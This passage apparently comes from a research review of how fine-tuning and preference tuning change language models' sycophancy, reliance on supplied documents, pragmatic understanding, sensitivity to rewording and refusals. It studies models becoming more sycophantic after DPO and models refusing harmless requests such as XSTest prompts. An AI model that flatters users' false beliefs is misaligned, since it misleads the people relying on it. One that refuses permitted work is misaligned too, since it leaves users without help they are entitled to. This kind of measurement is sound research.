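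The correlation alone is harder to interpret because larger models were often more sycophantic, so pairs that differed greatly in sycophancy often differed greatly in ability too. Reversing the labels doesn't separate sycophancy from ability either, since it reverses both.

Six other preference methods, including KTO and ORPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

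The comparisons did not openly reward flattery. Only 4% of the preference data had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. The preferred answers agreed with the user's stance in 5.9% of cases and the rejected ones in 6.4%. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. So a reward for agreeing with false beliefs, the mechanism Shapira and colleagues analysed, can't easily explain the increase. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs whose activations most resembled the change in behaviour, but the trained model was as sycophantic as before.

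Tülu 3 used different preference data, in which a GPT model had judged answers from a varied pool of models. Its official DPO checkpoint was slightly less sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' rebuttal results and Yao and colleagues' "Are you sure?" results. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, DPO more than doubled the SFT checkpoint's rate of sycophancy. DPO from the same starting model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the answers in the preference data.

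Blank and colleagues recommend choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge choose among answers from many models. The second option can still raise sycophancy. Training Olmo 3 only on its GPT-judged pairs did so, though by less than half as much as training on the full dataset. A judge that selects for quality will tend to favour answers from larger models, which are often more sycophantic.

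## Use of supplied text and implied meaning, measured at each training stage

The sycophancy tests mostly reward a model for keeping its answer despite something in the prompt. But a model also has to change its answer when a user supplies a relevant document, and to work out what people imply. Nearly all the evidence on documents comes from SFT experiments or from comparisons between base models and finished chat models, so little of it concerns preference tuning in particular. One study of implied meaning compares SFT and DPO checkpoints of the same models.

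### Documents that contradict what the model learned

A knowledge-conflict test checks whether a model uses a supplied passage by making the passage contradict what the model learned in training. For example, the passage might name Lyon as the capital of France. If the model answers "Lyon", the answer must come from the passage, and if it answers "Paris", the answer must come from training. If the passage named Paris, the answer "Paris" could have come from either source.

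The test shows where an answer came from, but not whether it was the right one to give. If the user asks what the passage claims, or the passage comes from a novel, the model should answer "Lyon". If the user wants to know the real capital, it should answer "Paris" and ideally point out the error. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the term "situated faithfulness" for this goal of trusting the context when warranted. Most conflict tests measure only how often a model follows the text.

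### Finding one sentence in a long prompt

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, used a test without any conflict. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside long, irrelevant text and checked how many of the sentence's keywords appeared in the model's answer. They ran the test 400 times on each of eight open base models (7 to 27 billion parameters) and on their official chat versions.

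Most chat versions missed more keywords than their base models did when the prompt used the chat format. Most of this loss disappeared without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, found 92.1% of the keywords with the markers and 95.8% without them. The smaller Llama 2 chat model found over 99% either way.

Wang and colleagues trace the loss to attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In the chat format, the models gave less attention to the user's text and more to their own reply. Wang and colleagues think the models learned this from SFT examples that they could answer without the user's text.

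To test the role of attention, the researchers reduced the two Llama 2 models' attention to everything except the user's text. The 13-billion-parameter model then found 93.8% of the keywords, an improvement less than half as large as the one from removing the markers. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment based on results from the same test. Both models did slightly worse on DROP, which requires arithmetic with facts from a passage.

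The official Llama 2 chat models had also been through RLHF, so the comparison can't show that SFT caused the loss. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, because their fix changed only the SFT data. They added a special marker to requests whose answers depended on text the user supplied, and report that the models then used supplied text better when the prompt included the marker.

### Context use that rises and then falls during SFT

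In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) ran conflict tests repeatedly during SFT. They trained three base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three general SFT datasets. In one test, they asked about passages describing fictional world events, and in another they used altered biographies of 500 real people. In a third, they told the model to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

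When Llama 2 trained on an early Tülu dataset, the share of answers that followed the fictional events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then declined. For the sayings, the share rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Meanwhile, the average score on standard tests, including a reading test with accurate passages, kept rising, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the decline. The peak often came well before the model had finished one pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the decline.

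Goyal and colleagues narrowed down the cause by removing examples from another SFT dataset, Alpaca. They first removed every example that mentioned a country or a capital, about 5% of the data, but the model still became less likely to follow false passages about capitals. Keeping only the examples that came with a supplied text didn't prevent the decline either. The decline almost disappeared when they also removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the text. It apparently came from examples in which the text repeated information the model could already supply.

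Their explanation depends on how the SFT loss changes as a model improves. If the right answer $a$ has probability $p_a$, and $z_a$ is the score that the model converts into that probability, then training pushes the score up with strength

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\big(-\log p_a\big) = 1 - p_a$$

Suppose half the examples need the text and half can be answered from memory. At first, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on the examples that need the text and 0.7 on the others. Each example's push on the model is one minus that probability, so the pushes are 0.9 and 0.3, and training mostly strengthens the use of text. Later, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85, and the pushes are 0.05 and 0.15. Training now mostly strengthens recall, because the examples that can be answered from memory have the larger push and recall predicts their answers better than the text does.

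Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer model, in which attention to the text rises after the first training step and falls after the second. In Llama 2, average attention to the text also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that the shift in attention caused the change in answers.

This study tested only SFT. DPO also gives the most weight to examples that a model gets wrong, so it could cause a similar decline if most of the preferred answers would still be preferred without the document. Testing that would require the same measurements during a DPO run.

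### Bare false statements and coherent false passages

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their released, instruction-tuned versions. Both versions received the same text, without any chat format. In one condition, the text was a bare false statement followed by the start of the same sentence: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the other, a longer passage supported the false claim with invented details, such as an NBA career. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

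| Model | Bare statement, base | Bare statement, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models followed bare statements much less often than their base models did, but they still followed coherent passages nearly every time. The first result agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that post-trained models changed fewer correct answers when the original prompt included a user's claim. Removing the chat format largely restored the base models' behaviour in the sandwich test, but it didn't here. These results are compatible because a model can find a statement in the prompt and still not use it.

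Pandere and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a model that each weigh the earlier tokens separately. Before and after tuning, largely the same heads determined whether the model followed the prompt or its memory. Disabling the five heads that pushed the base Gemma model most strongly toward the prompt made it follow bare false statements 83 percentage points less often, while disabling five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Tuning therefore seems to have adjusted how strongly existing parts of the model act, rather than building new ones. The study tested no intermediate checkpoints, so either SFT or preference tuning could have made the adjustment.

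### Better judgement or lower sensitivity

Pandere and colleagues call rejecting bare false statements the calibrated response. It was the right response to these prompts, but every statement they supplied was false. A model with better judgement would reject more false statements while still accepting true ones that it didn't know. Let $t$ be the share of true new statements that a model follows and $f$ the share of false ones. Better judgement increases $t - f$, while lower sensitivity reduces both $t$ and $f$.

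The experiment measured only $f$, the share of false statements a model follows, which fell from 67.5% to 26.3% for Llama. Suppose the base model followed 95% of true new statements, a share we call $t$. If $t$ stayed at 95% after tuning, then tuning improved the model's judgement. If $t$ fell to 54%, the difference between $t$ and $f$ would be almost the same as before, and the model would have become harder to correct. Pandere and colleagues acknowledge that tuned models may give too little weight to true facts that a document states briefly.

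The results for coherent passages are evidence against the idea that tuning improved the models' judgement. The passages made the same false claims as the bare statements, including that Tokyo is the capital of Russia, and the tuned models almost always gave answers that agreed with them. If a model can correctly name Russia's capital, that is good reason for it to reject a passage that cites an official Russian website as evidence for Tokyo, even though it can be reasonable to give more weight to a claim that comes with evidence.

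The two conditions also differed in ways unrelated to evidence. The passages repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with an explicit question, whereas the bare prompt restarted its own sentence. A base model might copy the previous ending because repetition is common in text, and tuning may have weakened that tendency. For now, the safer interpretation is that tuning made the model less sensitive to bare statements, rather than better at judging evidence.

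### Fine-tuning with relevant documents

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) used SFT to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on hard multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were about the same field as the question. They tested the models with both sound and misleading documents.

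Models trained with more relevant documents did better on new questions when the documents supported the right answer. They did worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. This happened at every model size. SFT made the models depend more on documents without making them better at recognizing misleading ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that training puts less pressure on a model to store a fact in its parameters when the prompt contains the answer. In their experiments with simple artificial tasks, dependence on the prompt increased for only some tasks, which they suggest were the ones where worked examples in the prompt made the solution easier to learn. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, also found that training with context made models rely more on supplied knowledge and less on stored knowledge.

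This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who found that SFT on examples with supplied text eventually made models use that text less. The results probably differ because much of the text in their data repeated what the models already knew, while documents about hard professional questions are more likely to contain something new. In both cases, the models would come to rely on either the text or their own knowledge, depending on which better predicted the training answers.

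*Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made the model more faithful to such texts but reduced its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The score also fell considerably among answers of similar length, so the drop isn't only due to shorter answers. Like the Qwen3 experiment, this one tested fine-tuning on example answers, not preference tuning.

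### Preference pairs that reward following a document

Preference tuning can make models use supplied text more when developers build the comparisons to reward it. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA, a dataset of passages with altered facts. In each preference pair, the preferred answer follows the altered passage and the rejected answer gives the real fact. They applied DPO to four chat models and compared it with SFT on the preferred answers alone. The table gives the share of answers that followed the altered passage, first on ConFiQA's single-step questions and then on altered passages from Natural Questions, a separate dataset.

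| Model | ConFiQA, original | ConFiQA, SFT | ConFiQA, DPO | Natural Questions, original | Natural Questions, SFT | Natural Questions, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 50.8% | 51.5% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 92.5% |

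The large gains on Natural Questions show that DPO did more than teach the models the answers in ConFiQA. The models also became better at following explicit instructions to treat a fact as changed, although the training data contained no such instructions.

This is the only experiment here on supplied documents that compares SFT with preference tuning, but the comparison may be unfair to SFT. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalize the goal of following the text. But SFT barely changed the models' results even on ConFiQA, the dataset it was meant to teach, which suggests that the SFT run was too weak. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages to Alpaca, SFT did make Llama 2 follow altered biographies much more often. It didn't help with the famous sayings, and accuracy on a reading test with true passages fell from 76% to 62%.

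The results also depend on how answers are scored. On ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues give an answer no credit for following the passage if it also mentions the real fact, so an answer that reports the passage's claim and then corrects it counts as a failure. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* describes a related problem, in which two prompts produced answers in different formats and the scorer handled one format better than the other.

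On Natural Questions, 60.7% of Llama 3's answers before DPO contained the passage's incorrect answer and 69.5% contained the real answer, so at least 30% contained both. After DPO, only 8.5% contained the real answer. Some of the answers containing both may have been muddled, but others may have warned the user that the passage was wrong, and DPO would have removed those warnings too.

In every training pair, the preferred answer followed the passage. A reward for always following the passage therefore fits the data perfectly, and the data contains no examples of when to distrust a document. Bi and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, where accuracy at choosing the best answer changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, so the training had not erased the models' existing knowledge. But those questions came without documents, so they did not test whether the models could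 reject a false passage. Training that ability would also require unreliable passages for which the preferred answer rejects the claim.

Later projects have used similar data. *LongFaith* (2025) provides SFT and preference datasets with checked reasoning and citations, and reports that training on them improved answers to questions about long texts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) added ConFiQA to its training data to make a model rely more on retrieved text.

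None of this shows that training on ordinary preferences for helpful answers makes models use documents better. The closest evidence is mixed. RLHF increased the rate of unsupported facts in InstructGPT but reduced it in the small T5 model.

### What a speaker means by an indirect reply

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested whether models understand meaning beyond the literal words (pragmatics). In one example, a person leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague whether they are going to the gym. The colleague might reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?", or say yes and admit to having been lazy lately. Both replies mean yes, but the first is a joke and the second is a sincere explanation. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might choose it over the other.

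GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers, all with some training in pragmatics, checked them and kept the 650 of 1,298 items that all three approved. Asking about each reply separately turned these into 1,300 test items. The models were four from the OLMo 2 and OLMoE families and two Tülu 3 models, each with a base, an SFT and a DPO checkpoint. All checkpoints received the same prompt, so a change of format can't explain the differences between stages.

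GPT-4.1 judged the explanations against the references, first with a score from 1 to 10 and then by choosing between two checkpoints' explanations. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6, and DPO models generally scored 8 or more. These are the results of the direct comparisons:

| Model | SFT preferred to base | DPO preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
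| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

DPO won in all six models, by wide margins in most. However, the training data changed along with the objective, and all six models come from one institute and were trained with similar recipes. Yu and colleagues also report that DPO models' wins more often reflected awareness of social roles and norms, but the judge itself assigned those categories.

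### Whether longer explanations could account for the gain

Preference tuning often makes answers longer, and Yu and colleagues did not adjust their comparisons for length. In the one example they print of an SFT explanation losing to a DPO explanation, the SFT version has about 95 words and the DPO version about 160. An instructor in the example tells a nervous first-time skydiver that they have double-checked his parachute. Both explanations mention reassurance, but only the longer one mentions professionalism, which the judge cited as part of the reason for its choice.

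Longer explanations have more chances to match the reference. Suppose each point that a model makes has a 30% chance of matching the reference's main idea, independently of the others. An explanation with three points would match it 66% of the time, and one with five points 83% of the time, even if the model's understanding were the same. In the skydiver example, however, the extra words helped answer the question, which had asked for a comparison, by explaining why the other reply, a joke about the man dying, might seem flippant. The 256-token limit also kept explanations from becoming very long.

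Length could therefore explain some of the DPO advantage, but how much is unknown. On 50 pairs of SFT and DPO explanations, the judge's choices agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But people may also favour longer explanations, as they did with the Reddit summaries, so this agreement doesn't rule out an effect of length.

A style similar to GPT-4o's may also have helped. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and had rated answers for Tülu 3's preference data, which OLMo 2 also used, so DPO may have taught the models to explain things the way GPT-4o does.

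A test with fixed answers would avoid both problems. Yu and colleagues ran one, in which a model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no, but they report results only for base models. The OLMo 2 base models got 70.5% to 75.5% right, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3 in an earlier study, so much of this ability can come from pretraining. Testing the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the same questions would show whether either stage improves understanding when explanation length cannot affect the score.

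Explaining an intention is also easier than noticing one during a conversation. In the test, the model is told that a reply has a purpose and asked to identify it. The user with a headache after eight paracetamol tablets doesn't point out the implied question, so the model has to detect it.

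## Tests that change only the wording or only the meaning of a prompt

The tests of implied meaning scored whole explanations, so longer answers may have had an advantage. Other tests make one small change to a prompt and check whether the answer changes when it should.

### Why both kinds of change are needed

Suppose a tester asks a model how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. If the tester rewrites the question in slang, the answer should stay at 4 grams. If the tester replaces "in a day" with "at once", the answer should drop to 1 gram, although nearly all the words are the same. The first edit tests for unwarranted sensitivity and the second for warranted sensitivity.

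The table shows how four hypothetical models might do on 100 questions, each with one reworded version and one version with a different meaning.

| Hypothetical model | Answer holds after rewording | Answer changes correctly with the meaning | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one stock answer per topic | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacts to any change in the text | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Looks for familiar keywords | 60% | 50% | 25% |
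| Follows the meaning | 95% | 90% | 87% |

A tester who only reworded prompts would rank the first model highest, and one who only changed the meaning would see no difference between the second and the fourth. Even together, the two scores don't show how often a model passes both tests on the same question. If it passes the rewording test on a share $h$ of the questions and the meaning test on a share $c$, it could pass both on anywhere from $\max(0, h + c - 1)$ to $\min(h, c)$ of them. For the keyword model, the range is 10% to 50%. The tester also has to check the original answer, since a model that always says 8 grams would pass the rewording test.

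### POSIX, a measure based on probabilities

The prompt sensitivity index, introduced in *POSIX* (2024), measures how much the probability of an answer depends on the wording of the prompt. A tester collects $N$ prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ with the same intent and records the model's answer $y_j$ to each. The index is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{L_j} \left| \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_j \mid x_j)} \right|$$

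where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$. With two prompts and ten-token answers, suppose the first answer is 50 times less likely under the second prompt, and the second answer is 7.4 times less likely under the first. The two terms are 0.39 and 0.20, so the index is about 0.30.

POSIX doesn't require correct answers, so it also works for open-ended requests. But a model that ignored its prompt would score zero, the best possible score.

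Sharper probabilities can also raise or lower POSIX without changing any answer. Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives its answer a probability of 0.8 under one wording and 0.7 under the other, for a log ratio of 0.13. If training raises all the odds to the fourth power, the probabilities become 0.996 and 0.967, and the log ratio falls to 0.03. If the probabilities start at 0.6 and 0.4, so that the two wordings produce different answers, the same training increases the log ratio from 0.41 to 1.62. Since preference tuning tends to sharpen probabilities, a comparison of POSIX before and after it should also count how many answers changed.

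### reliable@10, a measure based on success

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, use a stricter measure, reliable@k, which gives credit for a request only if the model succeeds on all $k$ versions of it. If $z_{mj}$ is 1 when the model passes version $j$ of request $m$ and 0 otherwise, then over $M$ requests

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{j=1}^{k} z_{mj}$$

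The reliable@10 test uses the 541 requests in IFEval and nine more versions of each, written by a language model. Three versions reword the request, three add a compatible constraint, and three change the constraint or the task, for example from a blog post of at least 400 words to one of around 450 words. Programs check whether the answers meet the constraints, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste. The test therefore covers part of both halves of the paired design, changes in wording and changes in meaning.

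GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original requests but passed all ten versions of only 78.4%. On word-count constraints, GPT-5 passed 96.0% of the original requests and all ten versions of 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B passed 83.1% and 40.0%.

Part of this fall occurs simply because a model has to pass all ten versions of a request. A model that passes each version independently 96.0% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time, and at 83.1% it would do so only 16% of the time. Both models did better than that, so their failures must have clustered on certain requests. A less accurate model will usually have a lower reliable@10 even if wording has no effect on it.

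Rewording lowered scores less than the other changes did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings for 90.4% of requests, but passed the original and all three versions with an added constraint for only 86.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 88.9% and 80.0%. The ten-version score is therefore a poor estimate of how often rewording alone makes these models fail.

### SFT can increase or reduce sensitivity to wording

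An early comparison gave mixed results. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and OPT-IML, its instruction-tuned version, on prompts that differed in a single grammatical feature. In questions about short film reviews, replacing "may" with "might" lowered the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter OPT from 82% to 66%, while OPT-IML stayed at about 93%. But on longer reviews, rephrasing the question as a statement lowered OPT-IML's accuracy from 90% to 71%, while OPT stayed at 70%. OPT-IML had trained on both sets of reviews, so training on a task didn't guarantee stability. The second comparison is less clear because OPT's accuracy had less room to fall on the longer reviews.

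*POSIX* found chat versions of open models more sensitive than their base models, with the smallest gap for Mistral and the largest for OLMo. These chat models had undergone several kinds of training, so the researchers also tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FLAN, a large SFT collection, without preference tuning. The official chat versions were less sensitive than the FLAN models in most cases, but the FLAN models were much less sensitive when only the template of MMLU questions changed. The chat versions were not built from the FLAN models and were trained on different data, so preference tuning may not have caused either difference.

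In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of SFT more cleanly. They trained five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Conventional SFT computes the loss only on the answer, but they also tried other weightings of the prompt and answer tokens, 35 in all. They then took 5,000 requests and measured POSIX on versions that were misspelled, reworded or reformatted.

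Conventional SFT gave the lowest sensitivity in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. That is no worse than chance, because if all 35 weightings were equally good, each would come first in fewer than one combination on average. The comparison with the base models is more informative, because conventional SFT often made a model more sensitive than it was before training, including Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Giving the answer tokens less weight consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that full weight on the answer makes a model memorize response patterns. Sharper probabilities could also explain some of the increase, given how POSIX works.

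In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (August 2026), Choi found the opposite effect in smaller models. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used 10,000 examples with the same instruction. Choi then tested each model with ten other phrasings of that instruction and gave its passage rankings a quality score from 0 to 1 for each phrasing. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores.

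| Model | Before SFT | After SFT with a short instruction | After SFT with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

SFT reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Before training, the smallest model's ranking score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the phrasing, so it had a lot of room to become steadier. At 8 billion parameters, neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the effects of the two training instructions was. A third instruction, more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral 7B did not show it.

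These two studies may conflict for several reasons. Chatterjee and colleagues trained base models on general requests and measured probabilities, while Choi trained instruction-tuned models on a single task and measured success. After 10,000 examples of one task, a model may hardly need the instruction. That would make it robust to rewording, but it might also keep judging a passage's relevance when a user asks whether the passage is well written. Choi didn't test instructions with a different meaning, so sensitivity could have fallen because the models interpreted the instruction better or because they used it less.

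The measured effect also depends on how the tester collects answers. In a second task, on product searches, Qwen3 8B seemed to become more sensitive after SFT when Choi let it write its answer (from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171). When Choi compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors can't explain the disagreement.

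Comparing average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Two wordings could each score 80% even if 40% of the questions were answered correctly under only one of them. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single wording is rarely the best or worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular combination of wording and example. A stable benchmark average therefore gives a user with one question only limited assurance that rewording it won't change whether the answer is correct.

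### What changes at the preference stage

None of the rewording results above isolates the effect of preference tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues ran DPO on all of their SFT models, but the sensitivity scores they discuss were measured before DPO. They found that models trained with the best weightings still scored higher on standard benchmarks after DPO, but this doesn't show whether DPO made the models less sensitive to rewording.

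The closest evidence comparing training stages comes from *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026), which tracks whether features of a supplied text, such as how many words it shares with the question, predict whether a model uses it. SFT produced the same sensitivities in all the models tested. DPO then returned these sensitivities to about their pre-SFT levels in Llama 3.2 1B, but made Llama 3.1 8B even more sensitive to shared words. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects.

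The two Llama models were trained with DPO on different datasets. The direction of each model's sensitivity after DPO broadly matched the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in its dataset, which suggests that the data caused it. The models also differ in size, so a firmer test would train each model separately on each dataset. Still, the pattern resembles the sycophancy results, where DPO had opposite effects depending on which answers the training data contrasted.

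The same may be true of wording. Reward models can score an answer differently after a paraphrase, so training against one could pass on a preference for certain phrasings. But the effect on how the finished model responds to reworded prompts has to be measured separately.

### Harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes

Refusals are a good test of sensitivity to meaning, because changing one or two words can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. A model should answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, but it should refuse if the question names a person instead.

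Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* on this contrast, with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The harmless prompts expose a model that refuses everything, which the tests of transfer between kinds of harm could not do. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. Röttger and colleagues think models refuse such prompts because they focus too much on particular words. The Llama 2 chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, so the result doesn't show which stage taught them to refuse.

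Preference tuning could make such refusals more or less common, which should depend on the comparisons used. A reward model can learn to favour refusal whenever a prompt mentions killing, unless the data include harmless prompts that use the same words and for which the helpful answer is preferred.

The design of the reward also matters. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) compared a baseline trained on human safety feedback with a model whose reward included scores for following written rules about when and how to refuse. On a measure that balances safety against unnecessary refusals, the rule-based model scored 97.1 and the baseline 91.7. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so excessive refusal is not an unavoidable result of that method. The comparison is stronger evidence for specifying the reward carefully than for preference tuning in general.

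### When the same request gets different answers

In a paired test, random variation can look like an effect of the prompt, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Over the 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of requests.

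Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this partly to small numerical differences in the computation and partly to the judge. At least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. In a separate check, two judges agreed on 89% of labels.

A model that refuses a request 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of giving a different response at least once in 20 runs, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of refusals are close to 50-50. For most requests, the label never changed. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, perhaps because it is less clear whether fulfilling them does harm.

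The variation still matters for paired tests. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.8, and rewording the request has no effect. If the tester collects one response to each version, the two will disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

A tester who counted each disagreement as sensitivity to wording would report it in about a third of such pairs. To avoid this, the tester can collect several responses to each version and compare refusal rates. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.

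The same problem affects tests of ordinary instructions. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B each original IFEval request ten times at temperature 1, and it passed all ten attempts for 85.6% of the requests. Its accuracy on one attempt at temperature 0 was 92.1%. The ten-version test also used temperature 0, which avoided this variation.

Larsen tested only finished chat models. Preference tuning might make refusals more consistent by sharpening a model's probabilities, but it could also make the model sometimes refuse requests it had almost always complied with. Running the same 20 settings on an SFT checkpoint and the DPO model trained from it would show which effect is larger.

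### Survey questions and human reactions to wording

For factual questions and clear requests, the tester can say in advance whether an edit should change the answer. This is harder with opinion surveys, because people also react to wording. For example, they tend to be more willing to say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it, although the two mean nearly the same thing.

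*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared how nine models and people respond to edited questions. Some of the edits are known to shift people's answers, and others, such as typing errors, are not. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, particularly those trained with RLHF. Even a model that shifted in the same direction as people could also react to edits that people ignore.

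A person who answers differently because a question says "forbid" is showing unwarranted sensitivity, and an assistant is better without it. It is harder to defend a model that changes its opinion because of a typing error. The models with RLHF also differed from the others in their earlier training, so the result can't show that preference tuning caused the mismatch with human responses. The mismatch still matters to researchers who want to use a chat model in place of survey respondents, since a pilot survey run on the model could miss wording effects that will appear in people and suggest others that won't.

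## Comparisons of released models and a failure in deployment

Most people encounter preference tuning only in finished products, where its effects are mixed with those of the developer's other choices. Tests of released models show the behavior users get, but they are much worse at showing which stage of training produced it.

### Thirty-two models and questions of graded difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, is the most prominent test of this kind. It compared ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve models from BLOOM, an open research project. Seventeen were base models. The other 15 were "shaped-up" models, which their developers had adapted to follow instructions, sometimes also with safety training or output filters.

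The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer science questions and carry out practical text tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each question came in 15 natural phrasings. The models ran at temperature 0, and simple rules sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, a hedge or text that did not answer the question.

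Zhou and colleagues also surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed. They used the results to convert features such as the number of letters in an anagram into a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling "acknowledgements" scored 97.

The shaped-up models gave more correct answers than the base models, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Avoidance also rose little with difficulty, so the models did not reliably avoid the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

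Models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level of any task, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. One exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of up to medium difficulty.

### Whether fewer avoided questions means less reliability

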